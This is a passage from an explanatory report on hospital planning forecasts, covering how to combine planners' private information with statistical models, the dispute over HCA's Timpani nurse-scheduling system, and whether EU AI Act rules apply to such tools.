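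Both answers contain some error, so the software should scale them down. Let S be the variance of s and N the variance of the error in the answer, and assume that s and the errors are independent and average zero. Multiplying the answer by S/(S + N) then gives the lowest average squared error, which is S × N/(S + N). N is the variance of u plus the variance of v for a full forecast, but only the variance of v for an adjustment.

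The table gives the typical remaining error (the square root of the average squared error) when s has a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The model alone would leave a typical error of 20 minutes in every row.

| Surgeon's typical error on the routine part | Surgeon's typical error on the private part | Error after asking for a full forecast | Error after asking for the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
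| 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 14.9 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 16.3 minutes | 14.1 minutes |

The pattern matches what Ibrahim and colleagues prove for their own models. Asking for the adjustment has no advantage if people are perfectly consistent. Its advantage grows with people's random error on information the algorithm also has, and shrinks with their random error on their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

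By this reasoning, the example overstates the benefit of the new question. The surgeon underestimates the routine part by exactly 20 minutes every time, so software could learn to add 20 minutes to each estimate, turning 140 and 100 into 160 and 120. The question is worth asking when the error varies, such as 20 minutes too low for one patient and 10 minutes too high for the next, because no fixed correction can remove a varying error.

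The formula also suggests that a hospital should sometimes use only part of an adjustment. If a surgeon's adjustments are typically off by 10 minutes, S/(S + N) is 400/500, or 0.8, and the software should add 32 minutes when the surgeon says 40. The hospital can estimate this fraction from past adjustments and results.

#### Counting the same fact twice

The method assumes that planners can tell what the model has already taken into account. Suppose the model adds 15 minutes because a patient is very heavy, and the surgeon, not knowing this, adds another 15 for the same reason. The prediction is then 15 minutes too long, even though the surgeon was right that the patient's weight would lengthen the operation.

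*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who hold private information and may combine it badly with an AI system's recommendation. One problem it considers is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping sources of information as if they were independent. For example, a bed manager may expect a busy Monday because Sunday's census was high, then open even more beds because the model also predicts a busy Monday. But the model predicts this only because it uses the same census.

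Planners may also have reasons to give a false answer. A surgeon who wants to fit another operation into the day can book too little time, but can also say "nothing to add" when there is something to report. The hospital can check by looking at the operations for which a surgeon had nothing to add. If these regularly run longer than the model predicts, either the surgeon is leaving something out or the model underestimates how long that surgeon takes.

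### Feeding the planner's forecast into the model

Many hospitals already collect surgeons' estimates of operating time, so they can use these estimates without gathering new data. The model takes the estimate as an input, alongside the procedure and the patient's age, and learns from past operations how much weight to give it.

Ibrahim and Kim (2019), in *Is Expert Input Valuable?*, used one hospital's surgical records to compare models based on physicians' forecasts, models based only on data, and models that used both. The models that used both were the most accurate, so the physicians' forecasts contained information missing from the data. But simply correcting the physicians' forecasts worked about as well. A hospital without data scientists could therefore get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet that calculates each surgeon's usual error.

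The Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam planned its operations mainly from surgeons' estimates. *Can statisticians beat surgeons at the planning of operations?* (2013) found that statistical models often did better, but that the surgeons' estimates were a key input to those models. The study's main conclusion is that hospitals can correct surgeons' estimates, which are often too high or too low.

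These findings affect how to interpret the comparisons of surgeons with models, because a surgeon who predicts less accurately than a model can still help improve the model's predictions.

Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, found the same for a clinical prediction that matters to bed planners. They used records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at Mayo Clinic in Arizona to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Medical experts were less accurate than an algorithm and tended to overestimate the risk. An algorithm that used the experts' predictions as an input was more accurate than either. The experts relied mostly on facts about the patient that do not change and on simple linear relationships, while the original algorithm picked up more complicated patterns.

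It is less clear that the improvement came from information only the experts had. Dean and colleagues model the expert's prediction as a function of the same patient data the algorithm has. Such a prediction can help an algorithm trained on few patients interpret the data sensibly, but it can't supply a fact missing from the data, such as that a patient has nobody at home. Their theory does predict a larger benefit when experts know something the data leave out, and little benefit when experts merely repeat the algorithm or are very inaccurate.

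Dean and colleagues assume that experts make their predictions without seeing the algorithm's. Hospitals should therefore record a planner's estimate before showing them the forecast. If a bed manager sees a forecast of 104 and then writes down 105, that estimate adds almost no information the software can use.

Asking planners for their own forecast before they see the model's has a drawback if they become attached to it, as Kotzian and colleagues argue. This matters less if the software combines the two forecasts than if the planner has to choose between them.

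### Asking for a direction or an event

Planners can also contribute without giving a number. *Light-touch forecasting* (van der Staak, Basten and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at judging whether a statistical forecast was too high or too low and how far to lower it, but poor at judging how far to raise it.

Light-touch forecasting keeps the judgements that planners make well and involves them as little as possible in the rest. It was about as accurate as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it reduced the time people spent planning by 38%. Its main benefit is therefore the time saved, which matters to a nurse manager with ten minutes before a staffing call.

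In human-guided learning, the planner tells the software that a special event is coming, such as a promotion or a holiday, and the software estimates from past cases how much difference it will make. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) developed the method and tested it in a laboratory experiment and a field study. The field study used more than three million events from a partner company, according to the University of Arkansas' *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*.

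Brau and colleagues compared their method with four established ones:

| Method | What happens to the planner's judgement |
|---|---|
| Judgemental adjustment | The planner changes the model's number |
| Quantitative correction | Software corrects the planner's forecast for its usual errors |
| Forecast combination | Software averages the planner's forecast and the model's |
| Judgement as a model input | The model uses the planner's forecast alongside other data |

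Human-guided learning was more accurate than all four. It was about as accurate as integrative judgement learning, a related method in which the planner also rates how strong the event's effect will be, and it did better in some circumstances. So asking planners to rate the effect seems to add little once the software has past events to learn from. Ibrahim and Kim found that using physicians' forecasts as an input worked better than using data alone, but they did not test event reports, so the two results are compatible.

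The bed manager's five-day log, used earlier to explain forecast value added, also illustrates how these answers differ. The manager had a solid reason for only one of the five changes, made on day four, when a nearby emergency department closed. Suppose that a light-touch system replaces each upward change with an increase of four patients and keeps the manager's figure for the one reduction. Suppose also that past closures have added 14 patients on average.

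| What the manager provides | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (model alone) | 7.2 patients |
| A new number each day | 4.8 patients |
| A direction, and a size for reductions only | 6.0 patients |
| A report of the closure on day four | 4.4 patients |

A manager who gives only a direction leaves out their best information, because they would enter "up" both when a nearby department closes and when the day merely feels busy. Reporting the closure itself keeps that information and leaves out the guesses that did more harm than good. However, the software can estimate the figure of 14 patients only if it has data from earlier closures nearby. Otherwise, the manager would have to supply the number.

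### Testing whether planners know something extra

Before a hospital builds a system to collect its planners' knowledge, it may want to know whether they have useful information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's cannot show this. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, 2023) describes a test that uses cases with identical or nearly identical data, which no algorithm using those data could reliably tell apart. If experts' predictions still tend to be higher where the outcome is higher, the experts must be using something outside the data, such as a conversation with a patient or an intuition they can't explain.

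Two Tuesdays in March might have the same recent census and the same number of planned operations. A model predicts 104 patients for both days, a bed manager predicts 130 and 122, and the census turns out to be 112 and 101. The manager's errors of 18 and 21 patients are larger than the model's errors of 8 and 3, but the manager gave the higher number to the busier day. If the manager's forecasts are usually 20 too high, subtracting 20 gives 110 and 102, which are closer to the actual census than the model's forecasts on both days.

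One pair is weak evidence, since a guess would get the order right half the time. If the manager is right for 15 of 20 such pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time.

Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians decided whom to admit, though a simple rule based on a standard risk score could also have been used. Following the score alone would have led to modestly better decisions than the physicians made. But among patients with identical scores, the physicians could still reliably tell who needed hospital care, and a hospital that replaced them with the score would have lost that information.

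Passing the test does not always mean that a person has to stay involved. The physicians noticed things that the risk score missed, but a model with access to the full medical record might capture some of them. If a bed manager beats chance by knowing the surgical schedule, analysts can add the schedule to the model. The pairs also have to be close matches. If one Tuesday fell in the flu season and the other didn't, the manager may have beaten chance just by knowing the dates.

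The test can also show knowledge where there is none, because a prediction can affect the outcome. Suppose a manager expects a busy day and opens six more beds on a ward that is usually full. The beds fill, the census rises, and the manager seems to have known something. Counting everyone who needed a bed, including those who didn't get one, would avoid most of this problem.

### Do people and models do better together?

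Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

Combining people with an AI gave better results than either alone when the people were more accurate, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake. Hospital models are often more accurate than planners, so a hospital that shows planners a forecast and lets them decide should expect to lose some accuracy unless the planners have information the model lacks.

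In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) also found that private information mattered. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. Reading scans is very different from planning beds, but a bed manager might still gain more from a reliable feed of closures at neighbouring hospitals than from a better display of the forecast.

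Later work suggests dividing the cases between people and the model instead of having both judge every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that the best policy was to let AI handle the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and less because they distrusted the AI.

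For a census forecast, a narrow prediction interval indicates high confidence. A hospital could use the forecast unchanged when the interval is narrow and bring in a planner when it is wide. This seems to conflict with Revilla and colleagues' finding that people in retail helped least when uncertainty was high and the horizon short. But *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports field data from another large retailer, where managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when uncertainty was high or past data were scarce.

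The source of the uncertainty may explain the difference. If an interval is wide because a new clinic opened last week and the model has no history for it, a planner who has spoken to the clinic can narrow it. Nobody can narrow an interval that is wide because emergency arrivals vary by chance, and a planner who tries will only add error. A hospital should therefore send planners the days on which they might have information the model lacks, and an interval's width alone does not identify those days.

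The word "AI" may change how planners respond to a forecast. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report that managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts labeled as AI than after those attributed to a traditional model with an identical record. This resembles algorithm aversion, but the label alone caused the difference. A hospital that renames its old census forecast "AI" might see larger adjustments after a bad week, even if the software is the same.

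### Matching the design to the decision

No study seems to have compared these designs on hospital staffing, beds or budgets, so the choice has to depend on how often planners make the decision and how much time they have. Software needs many past results to estimate how much weight to give a planner's judgment. A daily forecast provides 365 results a year, a monthly forecast 12 and an annual budget one.

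Event reports seem to suit daily staffing best. A nurse manager can choose "nearby emergency department closed" or "operations moved elsewhere" from a short list in seconds, and the software can estimate how many patients the event will add or remove. Suppose the model's ordinary error has a standard deviation of five patients and closures always have about the same effect. An estimate from one past closure will then typically be off by five patients, and an average of two by about 3.5. A manager whose guesses are typically off by four should therefore estimate the effect of the first two closures, and the software should do so from the third onward.

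Some daily information concerns particular patients and won't fit a list of events. If the model predicts six discharges by evening and the charge nurse knows that one of those patients has no lift home, the nurse should report one fewer discharge instead of making a new forecast for the ward. For operating times, however, the model should use surgeons' estimates as an input, because surgeons already supply one for each operation and the hospital has thousands of past results.

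The private information adjustment suits monthly capacity planning. Planners have time to discuss each change, and they often know about new services and closures well before these appear in the data. Revilla and colleagues' results also support a larger human role here, since they favour human involvement at longer horizons. Suppose the model predicts that patients will occupy 340 beds next month. The surgical director reports a new list of joint replacements that will need six beds, and the head of community care reports a scheme for treating patients at home that will free four, so the planners raise the forecast to 342.

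Somebody has to check that the model doesn't already reflect those changes before accepting them. If the home treatment scheme began two months ago, a forecast based on the past six weeks already includes its effect, and subtracting four beds would count it twice. Two managers may also report the same change under different names. Twelve results a year are too few to judge one manager's adjustments, so the hospital should pool results from many wards.

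Software has almost no data to learn from in an annual budget, so planners have to supply the numbers and explain them. They can do this separately for each part of the cost formula. In the earlier budget example, the ward's forecast nursing cost was 10,000 × 8 × $50, or $4.0 million. If the hospital has since agreed to a 3% pay rise and a new service will add 500 patient-days, the price rises to $51.50 and the volume to 10,500. The forecast becomes 10,500 × 8 × $51.50, or about $4.33 million, and a reviewer can check the new price against the pay agreement and the new volume against the service plan.

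A finance officer should leave the model's trend alone unless there is a specific reason to expect a change. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people tend to flatten long-term trends and give ranges that are too narrow. If the ward's volume has been growing by 4% a year and the finance officer assumes 2% because growth "can't go on like this", the ward may be short of nurses for 200 patient-days, or 1,600 nursing hours. Covering those hours at the agency rate of $100 an hour would cost $160,000.

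Pressure from other people is a greater danger in budgeting than in daily staffing. At the retailer in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers' changes could make forecasts worse when stakeholders pressed them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy. A director who asks for $200,000 of savings gives the finance officer a target, not private information about what the ward will spend. The finance officer should include the savings in the forecast only when someone can name the posts, contracts or services that will cost less, and by how much.

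## Who can overrule a staffing system?

To overrule a staffing system, a nurse manager needs the authority to change its plan, time to check the plan, enough information to spot a mistake, nurses to call in, and no reason to fear punishment for changing it. The main public dispute over these conditions concerns Timpani, a scheduling system that the US hospital chain HCA Healthcare built with the data company Palantir. HCA says that managers review Timpani's schedules. The largest US nurses' union says that a central office in Nashville now makes staffing decisions that used to belong to local managers. Neither side seems to have published records that would settle the question.

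### What Timpani does

Timpani forecasts patient numbers and assigns nurses to shifts. An early description, Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*, lists three main inputs: the roles each nurse can fill, each nurse's scheduling preferences, and predicted patient volume. The software turns these into a schedule, which a manager then reviews.

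HCA Healthcare's own article, *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), adds that the program runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for a unit. It is also designed to put a suitable mix of experience and licences on each shift, because nurses told the designers that this mattered. Nurses can use a phone app to request days off, and to pick up extra shifts when a unit needs help.

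A Timpani schedule therefore sets both how many nurses will work each shift and which ones. The forecast mainly affects the number, while preferences affect who is assigned. A refused day off does not prove that the forecast was wrong, and a schedule can be unfair even when the forecast is perfect.

HCA has expanded the system quickly. HealthTrust's *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions* gives the figure for 50 hospitals, and El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports the latest count, which is HCA's own.

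| Date | Reach of Timpani |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Launch at nine sites |
| Around the start of 2024 | 50 hospitals |
| April 2025 | About 7,000 daily users, with more than 100 sites expected by the end of the year |
| November 2026 | More than 130 hospitals |

HCA had 186 hospitals when it began working with Palantir. If the total has not changed much, about seven in ten now use Timpani.

### What HCA says

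HCA's best-supported claim is that managers spend less time making schedules. The company's chief analytics officer says in *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that nursing leaders named staffing and scheduling as their biggest challenge. HCA staff said at a Palantir customer event that Timpani had cut the work from 10 to 20 hours a month to one hour. HealthTrust reports a smaller reduction, from 15 hours to three.

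Either saving would be large, but the company's figures are hard to reconcile. HCA Healthcare says Timpani has saved nursing leaders "hundreds of hours" since 2023. At 12 hours a month, one manager would save 144 hours a year, so two or three managers could account for that total. The phrase may refer to the saving per manager, or it may be imprecise.

HCA also reports that nurses got 98% of the days off they requested, but the article does not give the share that managers granted before Timpani. At that rate, if 10,000 nurses each asked for two days off a month, 400 requests a month would still fail.

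Improving retention was another of HCA's aims. Neither the company's article nor the early Becker's description reports whether fewer nurses have left.

### What nurses say

Wells and Park collected nurses' complaints in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. According to a Chinese news summary (格隆汇, *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”*, 2026), they held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. Nurses said Timpani had scheduled someone for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave, and left an intensive care shift severely short of staff.

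All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, the union campaigning against HCA's work with Palantir. Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is small and they cannot tell how common these experiences are or compare different types of hospital. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure how well the software works, and that the software has saved nurse managers a lot of time.

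HCA is right that 16 interviews cannot produce a failure rate, but a hospital doesn't need one to investigate an intensive care shift with too few nurses. It needs to find out who saw the problem beforehand and whether that person could have added a nurse. Time savings don't show whether managers had that power, since a manager could finish the schedule in an hour and still be unable to change it.

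A second union, 1199SEIU, makes other complaints in *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations* (2026), listing denied leave, ignored preferences, shifts moved to times that clash with appointments, and workers who lost pay because the system took them off the schedule. In the trade press, Twenter's *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (2026) reports similar concerns at several HCA locations.

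These are the main claims and the evidence behind them:

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Managers make schedules much faster | HCA | Company figures |
| Nurses get 98% of requested days off | HCA | Company figure, with no earlier rate for comparison |
| Managers review the schedules | HCA | Company statements and one unit director's account |
| Six shifts in a row, ignored leave requests, a severely short intensive care shift | Nurses interviewed for AI Now | Focus groups |
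| Denied leave, changed shifts, discipline that managers hardly know about | 1199SEIU | Workers' accounts, including text messages read out in contract talks |
| A central office has replaced local managers in staffing decisions | National Nurses United | Union statements |

Some of the complaints could be true even if HCA's figures are right. The 98% covers requests for particular days off, so a nurse's remaining shifts could have moved even if every request was granted.

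The software may have assigned six shifts in a row because its rules limited shifts per calendar week. Full-time nurses in US hospitals typically work three 12-hour shifts a week, and a limit of three per calendar week would still allow Thursday to Saturday of one week followed by Sunday to Tuesday of the next. If that is what happened, a better forecast would not have helped. A manager could have corrected one nurse's schedule, but only someone able to change the rules could have stopped it from happening again.

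### Who can change the number?

The phrase "a manager reviews the schedule" can describe very different powers. One manager may be able to swap two nurses but not add one. Another may be able to add a nurse, but only after someone else approves the cost. A third may only be able to report errors.

National Nurses United makes the strongest claim that managers have lost power. In *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), the union says that Timpani takes staffing decisions away from local managers and gives them to a centralized office in Nashville, where HCA has its headquarters. It repeated the claim in *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'*, a press release about its August 2026 protests, but neither release gives an example of a manager whose request the office refused.

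HCA Healthcare quotes a director at one of its Tennessee hospitals whose nurses worried about machine errors. She promised them she would review the schedules for accuracy. Her account shows that she checked the schedules on her units, but not whether she could add nurses to a shift.

Both accounts could be accurate. Local managers might review the monthly schedule while the Nashville office handles changes made shortly before a shift. Or the office might set the number of nurses while managers choose who works. Under either arrangement, a manager could fix an unfair schedule but might not be able to fix a shortage.

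Wells and Park begin their report with a fictional nurse who spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the scheduling system. She finds nobody and works a shift she had asked not to work. Her story combines real nurses' experiences, so it illustrates the complaint well, but nobody can trace it to a particular hospital and check it.

HCA could answer the question with a log of requested changes. For each request, it would need to record who made it, who decided, how long the decision took and whether the number of nurses changed. If local managers made most of the changes themselves, the union's claim would look weak.

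#### The case for a central office

A central office can be a reasonable place to make staffing decisions. When hospitals share a fixed pool of nurses, a ward manager who asks for another nurse cannot see whether a different ward needs that nurse more. For this reason, one programme manager at Indiana University Health, described earlier, assigns travelling nurses across several hospitals.

A central office often lacks information that nurses get from being with patients. National Nurses United argues, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that nurses notice signs that algorithms often miss, such as the smell of a patient's breath or a change in skin tone. That is a good argument for letting nurses influence staffing in the hours before and during a shift. It is a weaker argument for letting them influence a schedule made weeks ahead, because most of the patients have not arrived yet.

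The speed of approval also matters. Suppose a charge nurse learns at 3 p.m. that two patients are getting much worse, and the next shift starts at 7 p.m. If the central office takes three hours to approve an extra nurse, the charge nurse has one hour left to find somebody. A hospital could instead let the charge nurse add one nurse immediately and have the central office review the decision the next day. The office would still control the overall pool of nurses.

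### Is an hour enough to check a schedule?

The time HCA's managers save is time they used to spend looking at the schedule. If a unit has 40 full-time nurses who each work three shifts a week, a four-week schedule contains 480 assignments.

| Time the manager spends on the schedule | Average time per assignment |
|---|---|
| 15 hours | Nearly 2 minutes |
| 3 hours | 22.5 seconds |
| 1 hour | 7.5 seconds |

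The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because a manager who builds a schedule by hand spends much of the 15 hours moving names around and may be too tired by the end to notice a mistake. Still, doing so forces the manager to think about each nurse, whereas a manager given a finished schedule can approve it without reading it.

With a good review screen, an hour would be enough. The screen could list only the assignments that deserve attention, such as a fourth shift in a row, a refused request, or a night shift without an experienced nurse. If it listed 5% of the assignments, the manager would have 24 to check and 2.5 minutes for each. The list would include only the kinds of problems its designers had thought of, so the manager should also read a few ordinary shifts from start to finish.

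Corrections also have to be easy to make. In the data-labelling experiment described earlier, people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when it took extra effort. A manager who can change a shift with two clicks will probably correct more errors than one who has to write to someone in Nashville.

### Knowing what the number is based on

A manager who sees only the final number may overrule the wrong part of the calculation. Suppose an intensive care manager expects 20 patients and wants one nurse for every two, which makes ten nurses. The system schedules eight. That could happen for at least three reasons:

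| Why the system scheduled eight nurses | What the manager should do |
|---|---|
| It forecast 16 patients | Correct the forecast, if there is good reason to expect 20 |
| It used a ratio of 2.5 patients per nurse | Challenge the ratio with whoever set it |
| It calculated a need for ten, but only eight were available | Look for two more nurses |

Any of these causes could have left the intensive care shift in the AI Now report severely short of staff. If the system didn't show the reason, a manager might spend an hour disputing the forecast when the problem was that nobody was free to work.

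According to the 格隆汇 summary, Wells and Park found that hospitals often introduce AI tools without telling nurses exactly what will change, and that it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. A nurse who does not know whether software, a manager or a central office set the staffing level does not know whom to ask to change it.

#### Scores that nurses could not argue with

Patient acuity scores can make it harder to ask for help. Acuity is how ill a patient is and how much nursing care they need. Hospitals use these scores because two wards with the same number of patients can need very different numbers of nurses.

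For example, an intensive care unit with ten patients needs five nurses if each nurse cares for two patients. But if two patients are so ill that each needs their own nurse, the unit needs six nurses, two for those patients and four for the other eight. If patients' needs are rated low, medium or high, a nurse can point to the two patients rated "high" and ask for a sixth nurse.

In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I’m a neurology ICU nurse. The creep of AI in our hospitals terrifies me*, a nurse describes a new hospital system that gave each patient a score with no upper limit instead of sorting patients into low, medium and high need. The nurse says nobody understood the score, and nurses could no longer point to it to argue that a patient was too sick to share a nurse.

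This is one nurse's account, and it does not show that the scores were wrong. A detailed score may predict workload better than three broad categories. But a nurse cannot use a score of 340 to ask for more staff unless the hospital has said which scores justify an extra nurse. The hospital could publish that threshold with little effort and keep the more detailed score.

Advisory Board (2024) reports on a union survey that asked nurses about systems that predict patients' outcomes, risk of complications and discharge needs. Among nurses whose workplaces used such systems, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. The survey was not about staffing software, although predictions of discharge needs can affect bed plans. The union has a position on AI, so respondents may have been more critical than nurses in general.

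If nurses could change the scores freely, those on short-staffed wards could pad them, as managers sometimes pad budget requests. A nurse could instead add a second score beside the original, with a reason, so that the person who assigns staff sees both.

### Finding and paying for another nurse

A manager with full authority still needs available nurses. At Hackensack, leaders often wanted to follow the recommendation but could not find enough nurses. Timpani's app may help by showing staff which units need extra people, but it will help less if most of the nurses who see the message have already worked their three shifts that week.

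HCA says that an industry-wide staff shortage was one of the reasons it developed Timpani. Wells and Park dispute that there is a shortage of nurses and blame understaffing on hospitals that cut costs. A nurse quoted by National Nurses United says that HCA should hire more nurses and has more than enough money to do so.

The disagreement affects what kind of authority a manager needs. If nurses are willing to work but the hospital has not budgeted for them, the manager needs permission to spend money. At the $67.50 an hour that Hu and colleagues assumed for a surge nurse, one extra nurse for a 12-hour shift costs $810. A manager who may change the schedule but may not approve that expense can only request the extra nurse. If no nurses are available at a price the hospital can afford, the manager instead needs the power to postpone admissions or move patients.

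The scheduling system could also affect how many nurses there are to call. Nurses with little control over their shifts have more stress and lower job satisfaction, according to research that Gerlach (2025) summarises. If nurses feel that Timpani ignores their requests, some may leave, which would make HCA's shifts harder to staff. If the software does meet 98% of requests for days off, fewer may leave. It would help to compare turnover in units before and after they adopted Timpani with turnover in units still waiting for it.

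### The cost of saying no

Managers may stop overruling a system if each override counts against them. Suppose a hospital expects managers to stay within 1% of the recommended nursing hours. If the recommendation for a unit is ten nurses on each 12-hour shift, day and night, the total is 6,720 hours over four weeks, and 1% of that is about 67 hours. The manager can then add one nurse to at most five of the 56 shifts.

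If the forecast is too low on eight shifts that month, the manager has to choose between missing the target and leaving three shifts short. The hospital could truthfully say that the manager makes the final decision every time. A rule like this would also make the software look good, because the record would show managers agreeing with it on almost every shift.

Hospitals need some limit on adding nurses. A manager who added one to every shift would spend about $45,000 extra in four weeks. But if patient numbers usually rise later on the days a manager adds nurses, that manager is using good information, even if the unit goes over its allotted hours.

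The union 1199SEIU says HCA workers have received disciplinary marks that their managers knew little or nothing about. If software moves a shift and the nurse misses it, a manager who knows about the change can excuse the absence, but only if they hear about the mark. Hospitals could avoid this problem by requiring a named manager to approve each mark before it takes effect.

### What unions have won so far

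Unions have begun to write limits on AI into their contracts. National Nurses United's *Nurses at 17 HCA facilities in six states ratify new union contracts* describes three-year agreements negotiated in 2024 that give nurses a say in how hospitals introduce new technology such as AI. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*, an HCA spokesperson said the company works closely with doctors and nurses to develop technology that reduces paperwork and leaves them more time for patients.

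Having a say in how a hospital introduces software does not by itself let nurses change staffing on a given night. That say may also have come late, because Timpani was already running in about 50 HCA hospitals when the 2024 talks began. In April 2026, National Nurses United complained that HCA hospitals had refused to tell its nurses the extent of the company's work with Palantir or how it protected patients' and workers' data. By the union's account, the contracts had not given nurses enough information to have much of a say.

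The union's campaign is about more than scheduling. Its August 2026 protests in eight cities focused mainly on Palantir's work for US immigration authorities. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that HCA nurses planned another protest in Tampa on 2 December to demand that HCA end its Palantir contracts. A better way to override the software would not satisfy nurses who object to Palantir itself. But the union does not rule out that AI could help its members, according to Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals*.

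In talks that began in April 2026 and cover 19 HCA hospitals in Florida, 1199SEIU negotiators gave the company six pages of proposals about the Timpani system. In New York, nurses won AI safeguards and a 12% raise in a tentative deal to end a monthlong strike (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026).

Where the law does not settle who may overrule the software, a contract could name the person on each shift who may add a nurse. It could also set a spending limit that is enough for at least one extra nurse and give any central office 30 minutes to object. A nurse who thought a shift was unsafe would then know whom to call, and the hospital would have a record of the answer.

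## What do laws and professional standards require?

Most planning forecasts fall outside the rules on AI in hospitals. Lawmakers wrote those rules mainly for software that helps clinicians treat a patient or helps employers judge a worker, and a forecast of tomorrow's census does neither. Nurse schedules come closer to being covered, because they set when particular people work. English hospitals must combine a staffing tool with the judgement of senior nurses, under staffing guidance that predates the AI rules.

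| Rule | Written for | Bed forecast | Nurse schedule | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Risky uses of AI, from December 2027 | Outside | Inside if it assigns work by behaviour or personal traits | Outside |
| Section 1557 rule (US) | Discrimination in patient care | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| HTI-1 (US, under revision) | Certified patient records software | Inside if part of that software | Same | Same |
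| SB 947 (California) | Discipline and dismissal, from July 2027 | Hardly affected | Partly inside | Hardly affected |
| AB 1979 (California) | Clinical judgement | Usually outside | Usually outside | Outside |
| Joint Commission guidance (US, voluntary) | AI in hospital care and operations | Inside | Inside | Probably inside |
| English staffing guidance | Safe staffing | Outside | Inside, for the number of nurses | Outside |

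Whether a rule applies to software can depend on how a hospital uses it. Software that predicts a shortage of ten beds is forecasting for planning, but software that picks the ten patients to send home directly affects their care.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists many of the uses that qualify as high-risk. Two of these are close to hospital planning. One is triage, or sorting emergency patients by urgency. The other is managing workers, which covers systems that make decisions affecting employment terms, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance.

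A bed forecast is not on the list, because it predicts how many patients will come without ranking them. If a hospital used the same software to decide which waiting patient a doctor should see first, the software would be a triage system. A triage tool that is also a medical device must also meet the EU's medical device rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

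Nurse scheduling software is harder to classify. Software that divides a census forecast by a staffing ratio and recommends 22 nurses probably falls outside the category, because it decides nothing about any particular nurse. Software that gives unpopular shifts to the nurses it predicts are least likely to call in sick falls inside, because it allocates work by individual behaviour. A system like HCA's, which assigns named nurses by role and preference, could be classified either way. A hospital could argue that a nursing licence is a qualification, not a personal trait, but a nurse could reply that working hours are part of the terms of employment.

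The software may still be classed as high-risk even if a manager approves the schedule. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final one. She is describing the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that these exemptions are narrow under the guidelines.

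Annex III does not list forecasts of next year's nursing costs either. It could cover a cost model that a public hospital used to decide who may have a service, because it includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for healthcare.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

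A nurse manager who could only report errors to a central office would hardly meet that standard. Neither article requires hospitals to have extra nurses available to call in, or expressly protects a manager whose overrides count against a budget target.

Hospitals do not have to meet these duties yet. The deadline for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law postponing the deadline came into force six days before the original date.

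### US federal rules

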